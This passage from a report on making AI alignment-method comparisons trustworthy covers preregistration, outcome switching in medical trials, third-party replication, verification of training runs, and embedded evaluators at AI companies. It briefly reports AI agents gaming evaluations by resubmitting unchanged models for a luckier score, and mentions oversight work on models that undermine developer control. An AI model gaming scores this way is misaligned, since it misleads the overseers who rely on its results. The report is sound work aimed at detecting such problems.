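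The number of benchmarks also mattered. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks they hadn't seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Using several benchmarks at once was sound, even though it produced so many human zeros.

### The summary and the full report

Anthropic's public summary says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities" for all ten faults. But in the full report, Chen and colleagues write that their check rules out a collapse in general abilities and can't show that they are unchanged. The check rejected a method only when the drop in an ability was statistically clear, which with 200 to 300 questions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

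One ability, following instructions, does seem to have gotten worse. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check. But if the methods had no effect on this ability, ten drops out of ten would be as unlikely as the ten wins on the held-out tests, so anyone who accepts the wins as real has the same reason to accept the drops.

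The public summary also describes an experiment on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is again the best of many attempts, and here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's score on Petri, so Petri can't also serve as an independent check.

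According to the summary, the winning data made this method about 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production training. The full report instead compares the amount of data with the amount used for published open models, and limits the finding to the ten faults measured. Production training has many other purposes, so it would need more data even if it were equally efficient.

The study repeated its runs for some comparisons but not for others. The team ran 30 searches in which agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they didn't, and found similar results. But it ran each version of the agents' system only once when testing which parts matter. Agents without access to one another's results closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23% for the full system. Repeated searches differed by more than these versions did, so the team describes the ranking as only suggestive.

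There is good evidence that a cheap automated search can find training methods that reduce a known, measurable fault in a small model. There is also fairly good evidence that, for most of the faults tested, these methods beat untested ideas from experienced people on the benchmarks the agents could work on. But we can't tell from the study whether the agents are better researchers than the people. To test that, Anthropic could give both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback, retrain each side's best method with new seeds, and compare the results on a test neither side had seen.

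## What registration and reporting rules would require

A developer who has seen the results can choose which runs to count, which metric to emphasise and whether to publish. Registration removes most of these choices by making the developer file a plan in a public, dated record before any results exist. Medicine has had a registration rule for two decades, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

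### Registration of medical trials

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require, as a condition of publication, that trials be registered before they start. A full entry states the treatment, the planned number of patients, who may take part, and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked. Thousands of journals now claim to follow the rule, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023).

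Many journals did not enforce the rule that trials be registered in advance. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015) checked five psychiatry journals that had this rule. Of the 181 trials the rule covered, researchers never registered 21 and registered 61 late. About half of the late registrations came a year or more after the trial began.

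Results from heart research support registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

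In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as a shift in placebo use, because the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed.

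The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Judging by Kaplan and Irvin's list, about half the earlier trials used surrogates such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This can't explain the whole decline, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

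A much better study would randomly choose half of a group of trials and require those to be registered. Such experiments are rare. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) found 105 studies of measures meant to make research more reliable, only five of which were randomized experiments.

### Outcomes that change after registration

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. It looked for outcome switching, which means dropping, adding or swapping outcomes after making the plan. It counted an outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared the change.

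Even by that generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. Researchers added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. Many of the discrepancies involved only secondary outcomes, so the figure of 58 somewhat overstates the problem. But in 13 trials the researchers left out a primary outcome.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials broke.

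Larger studies also find that switching is common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* combined 70 articles and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of those changes may have been open and justified, since many of the articles didn't record whether researchers had disclosed them. But in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026), researchers disclosed the change in only about a tenth of the 51 trials with altered outcomes. They registered nearly all the changes after the trial had finished collecting its main data.

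Trials that switch outcomes also tend to report larger benefits. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials. The odds ratios in those trials were on average 0.84 times those in the others, and a lower ratio means a larger benefit. If a typical trial without a change reported a 20% cut in the odds of a bad outcome, a typical trial with a change would report a cut of about 33%. Excluding trials with more than two groups of patients nearly eliminated the gap, so its size is uncertain.

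The rules would probably have to give someone the specific job of checking each paper against its registered plan, with the power to hold up publication. Making the plan available to reviewers isn't enough. In one experiment, researchers sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, and this did not reduce discrepancies between the registration and the published paper.

### The CONSORT reporting standard

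CONSORT, which dates from 1996, is a checklist of what researchers should include in a trial report. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Researchers have to say where readers can find the registration, the full plan and the statistical code. They must also describe the funder's role and declare any outcomes or analyses they did not plan in advance.

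Under a new item, researchers should report how they actually gave both the treatment and the comparator. In an alignment paper, this would mean reporting the baseline's settings as fully as the new method's, along with any failed or restarted runs.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 16,604 trials, which found that journals endorsing the CONSORT reporting guideline published more complete reports on 25 of the 27 items examined. This may be because better journals are more likely to endorse it. Complete reporting can't fix a biased comparison, but it can help readers recognize one. If a developer accurately reports that it tried one setting for DPO and 40 for its own method, readers will know to distrust the result.

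### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the study before the researchers collect any data. If they follow the plan, the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). The format deals with selective publication as well as switching, because neither the researchers nor the editors can reject a result they dislike.

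*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would account for some of the gap, but it is still hard to believe that 96% of a field's hypotheses are right.

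Registration without a journal's promise to publish has a more mixed record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers, about a tenth of them registered. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) studied a small register for parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. The register's administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, and researchers can't change or withdraw the plan once testing starts.

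| Study | Type of registration | Positive results: registered | Positive results: unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Plan reviewed, publication promised | 44% | 96% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Plan deposited, usually with little scrutiny | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Various | 45% | 56% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Plan reviewed and permanent | 16% | 47% |

The studies counted positive results differently, so only the gaps within each row are useful. The gaps are largest where someone reviewed the plan. One likely reason is that a vague plan leaves researchers nearly as free as no plan. Bennett and colleagues found that for 93 of 134 registered papers with a hypothesis, the original registration had either no hypothesis or a different one.

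Parapsychology makes a useful test because psychic powers probably don't exist, so most of its positive results are presumably due to chance or faulty experiments. Positive results were far less common among studies whose plans had been reviewed. This finding calls for caution, however, because Watt helped to found the register that the study evaluates, and 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results.

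Registration can also improve a study without lowering its success rate. In van den Akker and colleagues' sample, registered studies had a median of 216 participants, compared with 116 for the others. Researchers who have to write down a sample size in advance are more likely to work out how many people they need. A developer who had to state the number of seeds in advance might also work out how many were needed.

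### A registration for a comparison with DPO

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new method for training on preferences makes models safer than DPO does. The table below sketches a registration for that comparison. The numbers are illustrative, but a real plan would need roughly this much detail.

| Field | The developer's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each after the same SFT | Dropping a model on which DPO wins |
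| Data | A named version of one public set of 60,000 preference pairs | Switching to data that suit the new method |
| Tuning budget | 24 runs per method on each model, with every range listed | Comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline |
| Primary metric | Share of harmful answers to 2,000 new prompts, according to a named judge | Choosing the most flattering metric afterwards |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points | Presenting a trivial lead as important |
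| Limit on side effects | At most 2 points more needless refusals than DPO | Making a model safer by making it useless |
| Seeds | Eight per method on each model, listed in advance and not used for tuning | Picking lucky runs |
| Analysis | Average lead over both models, with a 95% interval that allows for seeds and prompts | Trying several analyses and reporting the best |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees a test score until all 32 final models are ready | Stopping when the new method is ahead |
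| Publication | Full results on the register within six months | Hiding a loss |

The tuning entry has to give the ranges to be searched as well as the number of runs. A developer could do the promised 24 runs and still handicap DPO by trying only poor values of $\beta$. The plan should therefore specify what the developer will do if the best setting is at the edge of a range, such as extending the range and adding four runs for both methods.

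"Harmful answers" is too vague for a primary metric. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one medical trial with eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. An LLM judge leaves just as much room for choice, so a registered plan should specify the judge's version, its exact instructions and how it should treat an answer that refuses at first and then complies.

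Eight seeds would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference on each model, if the standard deviation of results across seeds is 2 points. The developer can estimate that standard deviation from earlier runs.

Stating the smallest difference that matters lets the developer fix the possible conclusions in advance. Say the 95% interval extends 2 points either side of the measured lead:

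- With a lead of 6 points, the interval runs from 4 to 8. The new method is better by enough to matter.
- With a lead of 3 points, it runs from 1 to 5. The new method is better, but perhaps not by enough.
- With a lead of 1.5 points, it runs from −0.5 to 3.5, so the comparison is inconclusive.
- With a lead of 0.5 points, it runs from −1.5 to 2.5. Any advantage is too small to matter.

Without this rule, a developer could call the third result "a promising trend" if the new method was its own, and "no significant difference" if it was a rival's.

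The stopping rule matters because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A developer who compares two equally good methods at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The plan should also cover failed runs. The developer can restart a run with the same seed if a machine breaks down, but should count the resulting model if the training itself goes wrong, because instability is a fault in the method.

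The whole comparison would take 128 training runs, 96 of them for tuning. At 20 GPU-hours each, that is about 2,560 GPU-hours, or 3% of what Ahrabian and colleagues used to compare SimPO with DPO. An AI company could easily afford this for a method it wants to advertise. For a small university team it could be a serious expense, and smaller models would be a sensible compromise.

### Existing steps in machine learning

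Machine learning has gone further with reporting than with registration. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has had a checklist that asks authors whether they report their training settings, error bars and computing resources. They may answer "no" and explain why. Workshops at the conference in 2020 and 2021 tried a form of registered report, in which reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run. Neither step made registration normal, and only one of Intharah and colleagues' 69 SMOTE studies had a registered plan.

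A newer proposal, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), would require a confidence interval for every score. Evaluators who combine several scores into one would have to declare the weights before scoring, so that a developer couldn't give more weight to whichever tests its model passed. But the framework is mainly for judging finished systems, and nobody has yet tested it across real uses.

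Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers came closer to registration. Before training a model, each AI agent had to write a short paper without results, describing the method's objective, data and settings. The system froze this text before the agent saw a score and later published it unchanged alongside the result. A monitor compared the text with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the text omitted an important setting. An agent that edited its code needed approval again.

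Chen and colleagues automated a check that medicine has struggled to carry out. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours per trial to compare plans with papers, while a language model could probably do a first check in minutes. But a company should not use one of its own models to check its own comparisons.

Freezing the description prevents an agent from inventing a new rationale after seeing the score, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing the method that scored best. If an agent freezes 150 honest descriptions, the best of the 150 scores will still be too high. The registration for DPO avoids this by naming a single version of the new method to be tested with new seeds and prompts.

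### Whether new methods are too exploratory to register

Many developers would object that they can't plan the invention of a method. They try something, see how it fails and change it. If they had to register each attempt, they would spend more time on paperwork than on research.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory research, though it treats the difference as a matter of degree. Exploratory research aims to find what might work, so researchers need the freedom to change direction. Confirmatory research tests a claim stated beforehand and aims to weed out false positives. The paper argues that both are essential, and that the trouble comes from presenting exploratory results as confirmatory.

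On this view, a developer should explore without registering anything and say so when publishing the results. It would register only the comparison behind a headline claim such as "safer than DPO". That comparison would need new prompts, because a method chosen partly by luck on the old prompts would do well on them again.

Developers should also state in the abstract and any public summary whether they registered the comparison, because someone who reads only the blog post won't see an "exploratory" label in an appendix.

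AI companies also worry about secrecy and speed. A public plan could reveal an unreleased method to competitors. Journal review took more than eight months on average in van den Akker and colleagues' sample, whether or not the study was registered, and by then a company may have replaced the model.

Neither problem rules out registration. A register can date a plan within minutes and keep it sealed until the method is public. But a developer could deposit five sealed plans, each with a different primary metric, and open only the one whose metric favored its method. The register should therefore publish how many sealed plans each developer has deposited and open all of them after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

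### Running the experiment before registering it

A developer can train two models over a weekend, see which one does better, and register the comparison on Monday as if it hadn't been run yet. Someone reading the register couldn't tell that the plan was written after the results. Medical researchers would find this harder to do, because it's difficult to hide a trial while recruiting hundreds of patients.

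One remedy is to write the test after the developer has frozen the method. The developer deposits a hash of the code, data and settings, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. Someone outside the team then writes the 2,000 prompts, so the developer can't have trained or tuned the method on them.

Registration works even if the developer has already run similar comparisons privately. Those runs affect which method the developer registers, but if the registered comparison uses new prompts and new seeds, luck in the earlier runs doesn't inflate the published result.

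New prompts can't correct an unfair baseline, however. A developer could use private runs to find a range of settings in which DPO does badly, then register that range as if it were an ordinary choice. DPO's inventors, or a reviewer at the register, should therefore be able to object to the settings before the final runs. New prompts also don't help if they cover the wrong kind of behaviour.

Another remedy is a log of all runs. The training system would automatically record the start time, code version, settings and seed of every run, including those that failed. Each day the developer would deposit a hash of the log. The hash would reveal nothing about the method, but it would make any later deletion of an entry detectable. An auditor could then count how many comparisons came before the registered one and check whether DPO had received its 24 tuning runs on each model.

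A log covers only the machines connected to it, so a dishonest developer could try out a comparison on rented chips first. An auditor could check the company's computing bills but might easily miss a few short runs on a small model. Logs are more useful for correcting honest researchers who forget or discount their failed attempts, which is a more common problem. For example, a team that remembers trying "a few" settings may find from the log that it tried 60.

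## What third-party replication would require

Registration holds a developer to its plan, but the developer still runs the comparison. In a third-party replication, people who neither devised the method nor depend on its developer run the comparison again. How much they can find out depends on what the developer gives them, which may range from only the models' answers to access to its training system.

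### Four levels of replication

| Level | What outsiders need | What they can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring published outputs | All the answers from both models | The judge and scoring rule, which are part of the metric term | Tuning, seeds and any answers left out |
| Retesting released models | Both trained models | The metric term, and luck in the choice of prompts | Tuning, and luck with the seed |
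| Retraining on open models | The method, its data and the baseline | Tuning, seeds and selection, as well as the metric | Whether the result holds for the company's own models |
| Retraining inside the company | The company's models, data and computing power | All the terms, for that company's models | Whatever the company withholds |

Rescoring a model's test outputs needs no training. Li published the raw test outputs from the comparison of DPO variants, so anyone can apply a different scoring rule to them. A different rule can change the winner, as it did for SimPO and DPO at 7 billion parameters. But rescoring can't reveal a badly tuned baseline, because the outputs come from the models the developer chose to train.

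Retesting lets outsiders write their own prompts. Outside retests of published safeguard methods have sometimes found much weaker protection than the developers reported. To retest a comparison, outsiders need both models, but companies seldom release the one they decided not to use. Outsiders may also need legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours to protect third-party evaluators who test models in good faith.

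Outsiders have to retrain the models to tune the baseline properly and to see how much the result changes with the random seed. They can do this on open models without the company's help if it has described the method in enough detail. Checking a claim about the company's own models requires someone to repeat the training inside the company.

In the invented example from the first section, the 12-point lead consisted of a true difference of 4 points, 3 points from tuning, 3 from the metric, and 2 from luck with the seed. Outsiders who retested both models with a perfect metric would find a lead of 9 points. If they also retrained both methods with many new seeds but kept the developer's settings, they would find 7. They would find the true difference of 4 only if they also searched equally hard for the best settings for each method. A successful retest could therefore seem to confirm the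 method even though more than half of the 9-point lead came from tuning and luck.

### What retraining costs

| Study | Computing time | Training runs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | about 235 H100 hours | about 240 | about 1 hour |
| Mahadik and colleagues | 11,849 H100 hours | 142 | about 83 hours, including tests |
| Spangher and colleagues | over 30,000 TPU hours | over 3,500 | about 9 hours |

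Li paid about $3 per hour for an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. At that price, Mahadik and colleagues' whole study would cost about $36,000, and the registered comparison with DPO sketched in the previous section would cost about $7,700. A university group could afford either with a modest grant. Spangher and colleagues withheld their hardware details, so outsiders can't reliably convert their total compute into dollars.

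These totals can understate the hours a replication would take. Mahadik and colleagues left out jobs that crashed, jobs they cancelled, and the SFT that came before DPO. Testing took 3,395 of their hours, partly because they tested each model repeatedly during training.

Training time depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. DPO runs on Mahadik and colleagues' largest model averaged about 165 hours with the larger dataset and 18 with the smaller one. Replicators could save a lot of time by using the smaller dataset, but the best settings differed between the two, so the best method might differ too.

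Reinforcement learning can cost far more. The experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) used over a million chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A single run took up to five days on a machine with eight chips, or 960 chip-hours. The researchers trained at least four times for each combination of dataset and training approach, tested several saved versions, and reported the best result. Even at $1 per chip-hour, repeating the experiments would cost over a million dollars. If outsiders choose what to replicate by price, they will check many variants of DPO and leave the most expensive methods unchecked.

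### What AI agents change

For a small comparison, skilled labour can cost more than computing. Suppose a replication takes 300 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, it would cost $45,000. An agent in the same study cost about $4 an hour, so 300 agent hours would cost about $1,200. Adding 40 hours of human checking would bring the total to about $7,200. Both hour figures are guesses, but the saving could make it practical to replicate dozens of papers a year.

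Agents could also repeat a developer's mistakes without noticing them. Li's original code ignored the chosen seed, so an agent that reran it with three new seeds could have got three identical scores and reported a perfect replication. The agent might not find the identical scores suspicious, as a careful person might, especially if it had been told to reproduce the published number.

Another danger is that a replicating agent could try several versions of an unclear setting and keep the one that gives the published result. Some agents in Anthropic's study did something similar when they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

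The agent should therefore log every run, and a person should check the baseline's settings. The team could also test beforehand whether the agent notices a deliberate error in a comparison, such as a learning rate ten times too high. As with checks of registered plans, the agent should not come from the company whose method is being tested.

### Checking a training run that stays secret

A company may be unwilling to let outsiders repeat a whole training run, but it could let them check parts of one. Rerunning the training and comparing the models doesn't work as a check, because two honest runs with different seeds produce different models. A short stretch of training is much more repeatable if it starts from the same saved model and uses the same data in the same order.

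Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use this to check whether a developer really carried out the training it describes:

1. The developer experiments privately, then deposits a full description of one run before starting it.
2. During the run, it saves the model at the start and end of each segment of 50 steps, along with a list of the data used.
3. At intervals, it deposits a hash of these files on a public record.
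4. A verifier picks segments at random, using random numbers that did not exist when the developer made its deposit.
5. The verifier reruns each chosen segment from its saved starting point and checks that the model ends up in nearly the same place.

If a developer fabricated a share $s$ of the segments and the verifier reruns $k$ of them, the chance of catching the fraud is at least

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

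By checking ten segments, the verifier has at least a 97% chance of catching a run that is 30% fabricated, but that minimum falls to 65% for a run that is 10% fabricated. Raising it to 95% would take 29 segments. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the verifier checked ten segments and caught between 51% and 69% of the runs that were 10% fabricated, depending on the type of network. The 51% result was mainly due to bad luck in which segments the verifier drew.

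The verifier could rerun ten segments in under 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time went on the verifier's own complete training run, which showed, among other things, how closely an honest segment should match.

The method is a long way from use on language models. The largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, while an 8-billion-parameter model has 16,000 times as many. Small differences in how the chips did the calculations also made some untampered segments hard to repeat exactly, so the verifier had to allow a wide margin. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the public record or test the check against false logs designed to pass it. A developer who tampered with only one segment would usually escape detection, because the verifier had between a 1.5% and 12% chance of drawing that segment.

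Alignment training is often short, so a verifier also has to rerun a larger share of it to catch false segments. Mahadik and colleagues' main DPO runs had 2,031 steps, or about 41 segments of 50 steps. If four of those segments were false, a verifier would have to rerun 21 chosen at random, about half of the training, for a 95% chance of including a false one. With segments of ten steps, rerunning about 13% of the training would give the same chance of catching a run that was 10% false, but the developer would have to save five times as many copies of the model.

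Even a perfect version of this check would leave most of the reported difference unexplained. Nguyen and colleagues state that their method verifies whether a run followed its description, but not how the developer arrived at that description. A developer who gave DPO a terrible learning rate and reported it accurately would pass. The check would be more useful alongside the log of all runs described in the previous section, which would show how much the developer had tuned each method. The developer would still have to show the data and saved models to an outside verifier, but could keep them secret from the public.

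### Access inside AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of leading AI companies by independent experts with access to private information, including training processes and staff. They describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technical and organisational means for the top two levels don't yet exist. The proposal would let auditors choose their own metrics, which is important for comparisons of training methods.

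In their own safety policies, the companies promised much less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. In many of the policies, the company writes only that it "may consider" an important step. The policies also deal with catastrophic risks from models, and even a firm promise to let outsiders repeat a company's safety tests would let them retest a model but not retrain it with a rival method.

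Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which cites the essay, says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe models during training and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments.

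Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. Their access depends on what each assessment needs and covers some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as training data and source code. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

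State laws are moving in the same direction, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of how large developers assess catastrophic risks. California has created an official status for verification organisations but doesn't require companies to use one.

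### Finished models or training methods

None of the announced assessments is designed to train two models with different methods and compare them. They mostly test whether a particular company's models and safeguards are safe. But several will examine training and could check parts of a developer's comparison.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the review that comes closest to checking the metric. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If a test misses some kinds of deception, every comparison that relies on it becomes less convincing. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. That could reveal a problem with the training, but it would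 not show whether another method would have avoided it.

Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate, among other questions, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested training meant to prevent such behaviour. That earlier work is a useful precedent because outsiders helped test a training method before the company had to rely on it, but OpenAI's involvement means it wasn't a third-party replication.

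Third-party evaluators have good reason to watch training as it happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model, shortly before its release, can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Evaluators checking a comparison of methods would also find any abandoned baselines and unpublished runs in the intermediate records.

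Embedded evaluators could check developers' comparisons without anyone having to set up a new institution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A company could submit the claim "this training method halves sabotage compared with our previous one". Evaluators would then inspect the tuning records, choose new tests and, if the evidence was weak, ask for further training runs.

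A developer who says that a training method is better is also making a prediction about models that nobody has trained yet, so the claim needs broader evidence than a claim about a product. Kalkar and colleagues recommend tying each finding to a particular version of a system and checking again when the system changes. That is sensible for a product, but an audit of one model can't establish that a method will be better for future models. Evaluators would have to test the method on several models, ideally including one that the developer did not choose.

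### Three objections

**Replicators may tune the original method badly.** This is a serious problem, especially for complicated methods. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to RLHF, needed many months and hundreds of training runs to get a PPO baseline working acceptably. An outsider who allowed two weeks for PPO might have published a failure that was due more to the deadline than to the algorithm. Anthropic's advice conversations would also have looked nearly useless to anyone who didn't know about the rewriting step.

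The best safeguard is to reproduce the developer's own result before changing anything. If the replicators use the developer's model, data, settings and test but find a 4-point lead where the developer found 12, they and the developer should look for the cause before going further. If they find a lead of about 12, they probably have the method working. If the lead then shrinks when they tune the baseline properly, the developer can't easily blame the replicators' lack of skill.

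Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by studying the private evidence and publishing their conclusions. The terms of publication are then very important. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

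Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, a researcher might mention trying 60 settings for the new method and two for the baseline. Readers might learn this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo verified it in the training logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. That would be much better than saying nothing, but not as good as publishing a complete log.

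A company can fairly keep a method private, but that secrecy isn't a good reason for readers to accept a precise margin that nobody outside the company can check.

Paid evaluators depend on the company that hires them. Even if the contract guarantees them complete freedom, the company can decline to hire them again. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies also control the terms when they invite or commission evaluators. The history of sponsored drug trials is a good reason to take these concerns seriously.

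In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and other practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to do no other significant business with leading AI companies and not to be owned or governed by them.

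The current arrangements don't clearly meet all these conditions. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would have to show that none of this work makes it commercially dependent on the companies it evaluates. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work can improve safety, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence.

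It would help if the company paying for a replication did not choose the evaluator. AI companies could contribute to a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could assign replications by lottery among qualified teams. Evaluators would then have little to gain from pleasing any one company. They might still avoid offending the industry as a whole, so some of the fund's money should also come from governments or charities.

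### A fair protocol

A replication should protect the developer from incompetent testing without letting it control the result. The time limits below are only suggestions.

1. **Choosing the team.** The funder picks replicators who invented neither method and hold no shares in the developer. It pays them the same amount whatever they find.
2. **Checking the settings.** The developer and the baseline's inventors have 30 days to inspect the code and settings and suggest changes. The replicators decide which suggestions to accept, and publish all of them with their reasons.
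3. **Reproducing the original.** The replicators repeat the published comparison as closely as they can. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, they have another 30 days to look for the cause with the developer.
4. **Fixing the plan.** They register the tuning budget, seeds, main metric and analysis. Someone other than the developer writes new test prompts and keeps them private.
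5. **Running the comparison.** The replicators tune both methods equally hard, train the final models and test them. The developer can't see any scores before they finish.
6. **Correcting errors.** The developer has 14 days to point out factual mistakes and request the removal of dangerous or confidential details. It can't remove a conclusion or delay publication any further.
7. **Publishing.** The replicators publish the result, whichever method wins, with the developer's reply beside it.

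The second step helps both sides. It lets a developer prevent an unfair test of its method, and a developer that has approved the settings can't plausibly call them unreasonable if its method loses. The baseline's inventors need the same right, because otherwise an expert would check the settings for only one of the two methods.

The report should say how large the new lead is, not just whether the method "replicated". Suppose the developer reported a lead of 12 points and the replicators find 5, each with a standard error of 2. The new result is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the method still appears to work. But the two estimates also differ by more than chance would easily explain:

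$$\frac{12 - 5}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}} \approx 2.5$$

A difference that large would arise by luck only about 1% of the time. The method would probably be better than the baseline, but its lead would have fallen by more than half, and calling the replication a success or a failure would hide one of these findings. The drop wouldn't prove dishonesty, since results selected for being good usually shrink when others repeat the experiment.

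Some developers will refuse to take part. If the method is public, the replicators should still test it with the best settings they can find, and tell readers that the developer declined to check those settings. If the method is secret, they can at least report that the developer turned down a test.
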